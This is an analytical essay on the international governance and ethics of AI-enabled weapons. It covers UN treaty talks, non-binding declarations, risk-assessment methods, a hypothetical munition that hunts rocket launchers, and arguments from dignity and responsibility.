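The elements went to the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiating rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote before the conference that campaigners wanted negotiators to finish a binding protocol within a year.

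About 100 countries supported binding rules on a fairly short timetable, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Talks ran through the night into 21 November. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on *The Guardian*, says that Russia drew out the talks to prevent tighter limits. It also lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, although Ukrainian manufacturers sell drones that can finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots.

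As a compromise, states agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations refused to "negotiate" one, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Associated Press gives the word as "elaborate". A News reports that the expert group has two years to develop the instrument and will recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding outcome was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

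Apparent support for a treaty depends on what one counts. Of the convention's 128 parties, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 in favour of negotiations in August. By September the figure was 70, or 55 per cent. In October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate. Voting for such a resolution commits a government to very little. An earlier one, UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, asked states only to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

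These majorities cannot overrule an objector, because the convention works by consensus. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, which decides by vote. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Supporters could also write a treaty among themselves, as states did with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines after the same convention had produced only partial limits. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and five of Russia's neighbours withdrew from it during the winter of 2025–26. A treaty without the main military powers could still discourage manufacture and trade among its members, but it would do much less to reassure a state that fears one of those powers.

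### Whether existing law is enough

Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, according to the United Nations transcript. A government with different motives could still find this position reasonable. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon. If a commander can't direct a Dunlin at a military target, the attack is already unlawful. New rules could also become outdated. A ban on targeting people, for example, would cover a future weapon that recognised surrender better than a frightened soldier does. A careful state might also give up a useful weapon to comply with a software protocol that a state willing to bomb civilians is unlikely to obey.

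On this view, states should focus on applying existing law. According to UNODA, the UN disarmament office, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, has prepared a field manual of realistic scenarios, each with legal questions. Lawyers from several countries could work through the same Dunlin attack and find out where they disagree.

Supporters of a treaty reply that the law leaves the decisive limits open. It doesn't specify how large a search box or how old a sighting may be, or how many other lorries a commander may risk hitting. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations". Days earlier, for example, Turkey had accepted the paragraphs containing "must", including the one on legal reviews, only to the extent of its existing obligations.

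The law of war also deals mainly with how forces fight. It does little to stop a factory from building a drone that hunts people, or a government from selling one to a foreign police force. States can use a treaty to restrict a weapon earlier. In 1995, before armies had widely adopted lasers designed to blind, states banned their use and transfer. A simple prohibition may also be easier to apply than a judgement about proportionality, since a soldier wouldn't need statistical knowledge to recognise that a ban covers weapons built to search for people.

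The case for relying on existing law is fairly strong for weapons that attack warships or radars far from civilians, where a careful commander can apply the present rules. It is much weaker for manufacture and sales, which those rules barely cover, and for weapons aimed at people, where the rules require judgements about surrender and injury that no current weapon can be trusted to make. A binding treaty would add little if it merely repeated the law of war, as the ICRC fears it might, because most states must already follow those rules. To add much, it would need concrete limits on targets, areas, times or transfers, which states have found the easiest parts to delete.

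### Commitments without legal force

Governments have made broader promises in non-binding agreements. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) began in The Hague in February 2023, when about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

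The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the first summit and revised it that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. Endorsing states commit to carrying out legal reviews, putting senior officials in charge of the riskiest uses, training personnel against automation bias, testing systems throughout their lives and being able to switch off those that behave in unintended ways. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version left this out.

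These documents cover more than the UN elements do. The declaration applies to all military AI, so it covers Tally as well as the Dunlin, and its provisions on testing and training match much of what engineers recommend. At the summits, officers, engineers and companies could also discuss decision-support software, while the Geneva talks concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves. A ministry writing its first policy on military AI could take most of its headings from these documents.

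There is little sign that international rules have slowed deployment. A state can endorse the declaration without publishing a test result, and nobody inspects the state afterwards. The United States deeply cut its test office about two years after launching the declaration. Most of the states that most need reassurance about one another have not endorsed it. Those that have could make their promise more credible by reporting each year how many systems they tested, how many they delayed or rejected, and how many they fielded under a waiver.

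## Can these practices justify using AI-enabled weapons?

A government could test its weapons, train its crews, review every system and still be wrong to use them. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* makes a moral case that connects these practices with permission to field a weapon. Apart from the duty not to alarm rivals, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A state may keep armed forces ready to protect people from violent attacks on their basic rights.
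2. It must prepare for war in ways that minimise the risk of starting an unjust war or fighting unjustly.
3. AI-enabled weapons add to both risks.
4. Rigorous testing and a sound division of tasks between people and machines reduce the added risks.
5. A state must therefore do both before it fields such a weapon.

### Preparing to defend people's rights

For the first premise, Regan and Davidovic rely on the philosopher Cécile Fabre. Her *War, Duties to Protect, and Military Abolitionism* starts with a child drowning in a pond. A bystander who can't swim has no duty to dive in. But if he could have foreseen the emergency and easily learned to swim, he was wrong not to learn. Fabre calls the duty to learn a prospective duty. She thinks just wars often protect people, at home or abroad, from lethal attacks on their rights, so she argues that a state that can foresee having to protect them must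 keep an army ready, unless the costs are excessive. Those costs include harm to outsiders, who need not bear more than anyone could reasonably expect of them.

Fabre answers Ned Dobos, whose book *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020) questions whether standing armies are worth having. Dobos accepts that some wars are just but identifies five harms that armies cause. Training dulls soldiers' aversion to killing, generals may seize power, neighbours may attack out of fear, governments may use the army in unjust wars, and military values spread into civilian life.

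Fabre replies to the first four. The training is acceptable if recruits really consent and the state later helps them recover. The risks of a coup or a foreign attack depend on the country. She agrees with Dobos that a state should assume any war it is tempted to fight is unjust in some way, but says the state must weigh this against the risk of leaving people undefended.

UNSW's *International ethics* argues that the duty to learn to swim in the pond example becomes doubtful if the emergency is unlikely, if a portable rescue device would work nearly as well, or if the rescue might make things worse for the child. This objection is even stronger against a particular weapon than against an army. For instance, shelters and interceptors might protect a town from rockets better than the Dunlin, the imaginary munition that hunts rocket launchers.

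AI could reduce some of the harms Dobos describes and worsen others. A state that needs fewer people to fire weapons has to train fewer people to kill. But a general planning a coup would also need fewer soldiers to obey him, so soldiers' refusal to take part would do less to protect democratic institutions. Senior American officers insisted in 2020 that the armed forces had no role in the presidential election, and Fabre sees the need for that reassurance as a warning against taking these institutions for granted.

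The first premise therefore seems reasonable for states that face a real threat, but it only supports having an army and doesn't justify every weapon the army might want. To bridge this gap, Regan and Davidovic argue that a state is justified in developing AI-enabled weapons because several states are interested in them. In their longer report for BABL AI and the Stockdale Center, they say more cautiously that a state "may be justified" in investing, and add that AI might reduce civilian casualties. A rival's drones give a state a reason to defend itself against drones, but jammers and nets might work better for that than drones of its own.

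### What it means to minimise risk

The second premise comes from Harry van der Linden, a philosopher at Butler University. He asks how a state should prepare so that it starts, fights and ends wars only justly. His answers are much more demanding than Regan and Davidovic's. In *Just Military Preparedness (Jus ante Bellum)* (2010), he sets out six principles and concludes that the United States meets none of them. In *Drone Warfare and Just War Theory* (2018), he applies such principles to drones and calls an international ban on armed drones "morally imperative". He also wants a treaty against autonomous lethal weapons.

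Taken literally, "minimise" does seem to imply that a weapon should not be built if it adds to the risk of unjust killing, since not building it is the surest way to minimise that risk. Careful testing reduces the danger a Dunlin poses to lorry drivers but doesn't eliminate it, as having no Dunlins would.

Regan and Davidovic could reply that a state must minimise the risk while remaining able to protect people. British safety regulators similarly hold that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below that level, an operator must keep reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. On this reading, a state may build the Dunlin if it offers protection that safer means can't provide. But this adds the premise that the weapon is needed, which testing the weapon alone can't establish.

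The third premise also depends on the comparison. AI-enabled weapons bring new dangers, such as brittleness and opaque errors, but they may remove others. For example, a frightened soldier may fire at a car that fails to stop, but a machine doesn't need to fire in self-defence. If an AI-enabled weapon reduced the overall risk to civilians, the duty to minimise risk would be a reason to use it. The premise is therefore plausible if it refers to particular new risks, but much less certain if it refers to the total risk.

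The problem with the fourth premise is that a reduced risk may still be too high. In the earlier example of a search box with 20 other lorries, a stricter recognition threshold cut the Dunlin's chance of hitting one of them from 59 to 21 per cent. This removed nearly two-thirds of the risk, but about one flight in five would still end with an attack on a harmless lorry.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

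The conclusion is that before fielding weapons, a state must test them and divide tasks well. It doesn't follow that doing both is enough to justify fielding any weapon. Likewise, a surgeon must wash her hands before operating, but washing them doesn't justify an operation the patient doesn't need.

Georgetown Law's Center on National Security calls evidence-based practices "necessary" to mitigate the risks of AI-enabled weapons and justify their use, but does not claim that they are sufficient. A defence ministry could easily treat them as sufficient by announcing that a weapon is justified because it has passed every test and review.

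The claim that these practices are necessary is hard to dispute. A commander who launches a weapon without knowing how often it hits the wrong thing recklessly risks other people's lives, even if nothing goes wrong. Opponents of these weapons can accept this claim, since they would also prefer tested weapons to untested ones.

The claim that these practices are sufficient to justify using AI-enabled weapons fails even for a weapon that works perfectly. An aggressor could use a thoroughly tested Dunlin to destroy the launchers of a country defending itself. The weapon would hit only military targets, but its use would still be part of an unjust war.

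The practices can also fall short in a just war. Perry World House argues that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems could, in principle, pass a formal legal review. It attributes the problem mainly to how forces use such systems, which produce targets so quickly that people struggle to verify them or judge the likely civilian harm. Reviewing the software alone would not prevent that.

These practices are necessary to justify using AI-enabled weapons, but they are not sufficient. A government would also have to show at least that the remaining risk is acceptable, that no safer means would achieve the same goal, and that someone will be held accountable for mistakes. It would also have to respond to those who think that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong, however well it chooses.

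### How much risk is acceptable

Regan and Davidovic suggest that militaries may have to accept some risk of failure instead of trying to avoid all risk, but they don't propose a limit. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, offer a method for setting one. They adapt a framework from the UN's climate panel that divides risk into four parts:

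- **Hazard:** what could cause harm, such as the Dunlin's warhead and its habit of confusing crane lorries with launchers.
- **Exposure:** who or what is within reach, such as the lorries in the search box.
- **Vulnerability:** what makes them easier to harm, such as poverty that keeps drivers working near the front.
- **Response:** what reduces the harm, such as a time limit or a working abort command.

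They then use a matrix to combine a harm's likelihood and severity into one of four ratings: negligible, low, high or extreme. In their illustrative version, a "serious" harm is rated negligible if its likelihood is below 20 per cent and extreme if it is above 60 per cent.

That could let whoever decides how many of a weapon's flights to count together largely determine its risk rating. Suppose officials class the death of a lorry driver as serious. In a box with four other lorries, a Dunlin with the strict threshold has a 4.7 per cent chance of hitting one of them, so the matrix rates the risk of a single flight as negligible. Over five flights, the chance of at least one such death is about 21 per cent, which the matrix rates as high. Over 20 flights it is about 62 per cent, which is extreme.

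Blanchard and colleagues describe the matrix as a starting point and acknowledge that such ratings can be subjective. They recommend treating a risk as more serious when the evidence about it is weak, which would stop a programme from benefiting from a lack of tests. For example, a likelihood estimated at below 20 per cent from poor evidence might be treated the same as one estimated at 20 to 40 per cent from good evidence.

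Their next step is to compare the risk with what a community is willing to accept. They borrow a formula from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy:

weight = (*I* × *W*ₓ) / (*C* × *W*ᵧ)

Here *I* is how badly the weapon interferes with a principle, such as the duty to spare civilians, and *C* is how much the benefit matters in this case. *W*ₓ and *W*ᵧ are the general importance of the principle and the benefit. A high result favours protecting the principle, and a low one favours accepting the risk.

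Suppose a panel considers the two equally important in general, and scores the interference at 4 and the benefit at 2. The result is 2, which counts against the weapon. If the defence ministry persuades the panel that the benefit deserves 16, the result falls to 0.25. The formula is useful for showing where people disagree, but it can't establish who is right. Blanchard and colleagues decline to assign scores, partly because people might see the numbers as arbitrary.

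### Compared with what?

Whether using a weapon is justified can depend entirely on the alternatives. Suppose a state faces 100 launchers, each in a search box with four other lorries. Each launcher that survives kills an average of two people in a town, and each attack on the wrong lorry kills its driver. The state could do nothing, send Dunlins, or use drones whose crews choose every target. The results for the crewed drones are invented, and those for the Dunlins follow from the strict threshold.

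| | Launchers destroyed | Deaths in the town | Drivers killed | Total civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Crewed drones | 70 | 60 | 2 | 62 |
| Dunlins | 77 | 46 | 5 | 51 |

The Dunlin looks much better than doing nothing. Compared with crewed drones, it saves 14 more people in the town but kills three more drivers. The Dunlin therefore results in fewer deaths overall, but many philosophers think that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. Fabre accepts a version of this view. She thinks that, all else being equal, it is worse to expose people to a risk of wrongful harm than to expose others to a risk that nobody will protect them.

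All else is rarely equal, as she points out, because far more people may need protection than are at risk from the army. The comparison in the table therefore depends on how much weight a death that the state causes gets relative to one that it fails to prevent, which no test of the weapon can settle. The crewed drones come out slightly ahead if a death caused counts as much as five not prevented, but the Dunlin comes out ahead if it counts as much as four.

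### Who decides for the people at risk

Fabre also suggests asking what the people at risk could reasonably be presumed to accept. If the drivers come from the town and anyone there might be driving on a given day, everyone there has a better chance of surviving with Dunlins than with crewed drones, so they might sensibly agree to the Dunlins.

But the launchers and the drivers are probably on the enemy's side of the front. A driver in the box faces a risk of about 1.2 per cent from each Dunlin, against 0.5 per cent from each crewed drone, and gains nothing from the town's safety, so the state can't presume her consent. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that the main moral question about such weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly. They think some autonomous weapons could pass that test. The Dunlin would have difficulty passing it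 here, even though using it would result in the fewest deaths overall.

Blanchard and colleagues want a forum that includes militaries, civilians and humanitarian organisations to set the limits for the international community. They admit that it is hard to say who belongs to that community. It is even harder to include drivers in enemy territory in the forum, since their own government may want them near its launchers.

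Until such a forum exists, defence ministries will set the limits. A ministry could at least ask whether it would accept the same risk if the drivers were its own citizens. Asking this would expose a limit that officials accept only because the people at risk are foreign, though it wouldn't amount to those people's consent. Publishing the limit would also help, because outsiders could challenge it without learning when the weapon fails.

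### Could AI reduce civilian harm?

The humanitarian argument is that AI could help forces harm fewer civilians, in which case refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made an early version of this argument for autonomous weapons. He argued that robots don't feel fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that they can hold fire in doubtful cases because they don't have to protect themselves. Arkin expected these advantages only if engineers could solve daunting problems, such as telling civilians from fighters. Decision-support systems might instead help by finding civilians whom a tired analyst would miss.

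Blanchard and colleagues therefore count the loss of possible benefits as a risk of regulation. If a recogniser halved the number of mistaken attacks, banning it would also harm people, although nobody could identify which ones.

However, halving the error rate does not necessarily halve the number of mistakes. Suppose a unit makes 50 attacks a week and 10 per cent of them hit the wrong target, which is five mistakes. New software cuts the error rate to 5 per cent but lets the unit make 250 attacks a week. It now makes an average of 12.5 mistakes a week. If the war would otherwise have lasted ten weeks, the faster attacks would have to end it in four to keep the total number of mistakes the same. Governments may also start more wars if they expect to lose fewer of their own soldiers.

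Perry World House contrasts the humanitarian claims with reports that software used in Gaza to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm. It attributes the increase partly to the software's limited accuracy. It relies on other people's reporting, important parts of which Israel disputes, and doesn't measure how many civilians would have died without the software. Commanders' decisions about acceptable harm may also have mattered more than any algorithm. The reports are good evidence that AI doesn't make a campaign humane by itself, but weaker evidence about its effects when a force uses it to attack more carefully instead of more often.

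Individual incidents don't settle this question either. The Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly recorded that the Iranian airliner was climbing, but the crew shot it down anyway. In another incident, a Patriot's software misidentified a British Tornado. Neither system depended on machine learning. Answering the question would require comparing similar units with and without the software, and counting all the civilians harmed over a campaign as well as the errors per strike. No military appears to have published such a comparison.

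The humanitarian argument is therefore a good reason to test particular uses, especially those that can only give crews a reason to hold fire. Software that warns of civilians near a target could save lives even if it is often wrong, provided that crews don't treat the lack of a warning as proof that the area is empty. A commander can't yet rely on the argument to justify AI-enabled weapons in general.

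### The argument from human dignity

Some opponents would reject a weapon that selects people to kill even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons. He thinks it is profoundly disrespectful to let a machine select the victim, because nobody has then decided that this person should die, whereas a soldier who chooses to shoot has at least made that decision.

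If he is right, testing can't make such a weapon acceptable. Better sensors would change whom the machine kills, but they wouldn't supply the missing decision. Van der Linden has looked for a similar argument of principle about drones. *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (van der Linden, 2016) says that the legal, moral and political problems with drone warfare already support a case for a treaty, but that the case would be stronger if killing by drone were wrong in itself. An argument based on those problems may need revising if they become less serious.

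Critics reply that "dignity" is too vague to support this argument. *Is there a right to use military force* says the argument may be "more rhetorical than substantial" until someone defines the term, and doubts that a suitable definition is available. Older weapons also kill people whom nobody chose individually. A gunner who shells a trench doesn't know who is in it, and few people think this makes artillery as wrong as torture.

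Sparrow's supporters can answer that the gunner has at least decided to attack the people in that trench. This distinction is clearer for some weapons than for others. A commander who sends a Dunlin after a launcher that somebody has just seen has decided to attack that launcher and its crew, much as the gunner has. A drone that searches a city for anyone whose movements match a pattern leaves far more of the decision to the software. The argument from dignity is weakest against a system that shoots down incoming missiles, because its targets are not people.

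The dignity objection may also apply to systems that require human approval. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a target is male has hardly considered him as a person. If dignity requires a real decision about each victim, signing a list of targets does not meet that requirement, even though the weapon is not autonomous.

The dignity argument is hardest to defend when the machine is safer. Suppose a village can choose between soldiers who would wrongly kill ten of its people and machines that would wrongly kill five. Many villagers would probably choose the machines. Someone who still insists on the soldiers has to explain why the manner of death matters more than five lives. A person can believe this, just as many people believe that a state shouldn't torture even to save lives, but they would have to defend it with more than an appeal to what victims want.

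The argument is a serious reason to prohibit weapons that search for people, especially since nobody has shown they would be safer. It is a much weaker reason to prohibit AI-enabled weapons as a whole.

### Who is responsible for a wrongful attack

Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) raised a different objection. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians, there may be nobody to blame, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. The programmers may have warned that the weapon could make mistakes, the commander may have been unable to predict this one, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow thinks that fighting justly requires someone to be responsible for each such death, and that armies therefore should not use weapons that leave nobody responsible.

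War-crimes law widens the gap because it generally requires intent or knowledge. Suppose a Dunlin destroys a crane lorry and kills its driver. The engineer met the contract, the tester found no errors, the commander never heard about crane lorries, and the operator lost the radio link. None of them intended to kill the driver or knew it would happen.

A systems-level framework offers a reply because it covers decisions made before the weapon is used. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues that judging preparations for war lets an assessor trace a machine's conduct back to the people who delegated decisions to it during design. In the Dunlin's case, those people include the official who set no limit on false alarms and whoever left crane lorries out of the tests, and records could show what each of them knew.

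One objection is that if everyone in the system is a little responsible, nobody may be responsible enough to answer for a death. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Suppose ten people each make a decision that adds a 0.5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack, and the rules allow each of them to accept that much risk. If the risks are independent, the combined chance is almost 5 per cent. After a wrongful attack, all ten could show that they stayed within their limits.

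Tracing is a good way to find out what went wrong, but it doesn't by itself identify anyone who deserves punishment. Even if someone does deserve it, existing law may not apply to them. Lubin finds that the UN Charter, the law of war and international criminal law all regulate preparations for war too weakly. He suggests that states could write a treaty on military AI or, perhaps more often, interpret existing rules to cover more of what happens before a war.

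The best answer to the problem of many hands is to make one person responsible for the combined 5 per cent risk. That person should have to sign off on the weapon, with a duty to learn how the separate risks add up and the power to refuse. If they approve it without asking for the figures, a court or disciplinary board could judge the approval itself, without having to show that anyone intended the driver's death. Many states would first need to create such an offence or disciplinary rule.

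This solution could produce a scapegoat if a ministry names a junior officer who can't delay the programme or see the test data. The responsible person therefore has to be senior, probably one of the officials who approve fielding, but those officials are also best placed to avoid writing such a rule.

States can compensate victims without finding a culprit, and they should do so promptly. Compensation helps the driver's family, but unlike a conviction, it doesn't condemn the wrong. A rich state might come to treat the payments as a running cost of the weapon.

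The gap also exists without AI. Human soldiers kill civilians in honest mistakes for which nobody deserves punishment, and the Tornado's crew died through a combination of faults that nobody intended. The objection is serious if AI-enabled weapons leave more wrongful deaths without anyone to answer for them. They probably will if armies field them under present rules. The gap could be smaller than in some conventional attacks if the total risk had a named owner, records were good and the law punished reckless approval.

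### Whether governance makes the weapons respectable

Campaigners for a ban may distrust all of these practices. They can argue that rules for using a weapon well make it look acceptable when it shouldn't exist at all. A minister can point to the tests, the lawyers and the ethics board, and the public debate moves from whether to have the weapon to how to manage it.

Some evidence supports this worry. Blanchard and colleagues warn that the continuing development and use of autonomous weapons already influences what people consider feasible and ethical, before society has properly debated what it should accept. Georgetown Law's Center on National Security wants to move discussion "beyond the current impasse". A campaigner would say that the impasse exists because powerful states refuse a ban, and that moving beyond it may mean letting them win.

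The language of just war may add to the effect. Lubin quotes the philosopher Roger Wertheimer's complaint that writers on just preparation start with recommendations they already favour, then present them as principles of just war to borrow its prestige. The warning is fair, since testing weapons properly is good advice whether or not it is called a principle of just war. But the label doesn't determine what a writer concludes, since van der Linden uses the same category to argue for a ban.

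Davidovic works at BABL AI, an auditing firm that could gain more from a requirement to assess weapons than from a ban. This doesn't make her arguments wrong, and her criticism of language-model agents is unlikely to please the companies that make them. But the firm's interest is a reason for people without such interests to check any risk-assessment tool that comes out of this work.

Defenders of governance can reply that armies already use many of these weapons. A treaty that states may sign in ten years won't help people under attack this year, but excluding their village from a weapon's search box could. Refusing to write such rules would spare campaigners a compromise but leave those people without that protection.

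Governing a weapon also doesn't rule out banning it later. The 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines followed partial limits that many states found too weak, though one case can't show that regulation usually leads to prohibition. Records of what AI-enabled weapons hit could give campaigners evidence for a ban.

This reply works only if the framework can lead a ministry to reject a weapon. If the process always ended in approval with conditions, campaigners would be right to suspect it, however thorough its paperwork. Before a review starts, a ministry should therefore publish its grounds for rejecting a weapon, such as that it searches for people or poses a greater risk to civilians than the weapon it would replace. The ministry should also let reviewers recommend banning a whole class of weapons, and pay them the same whether or not they do.
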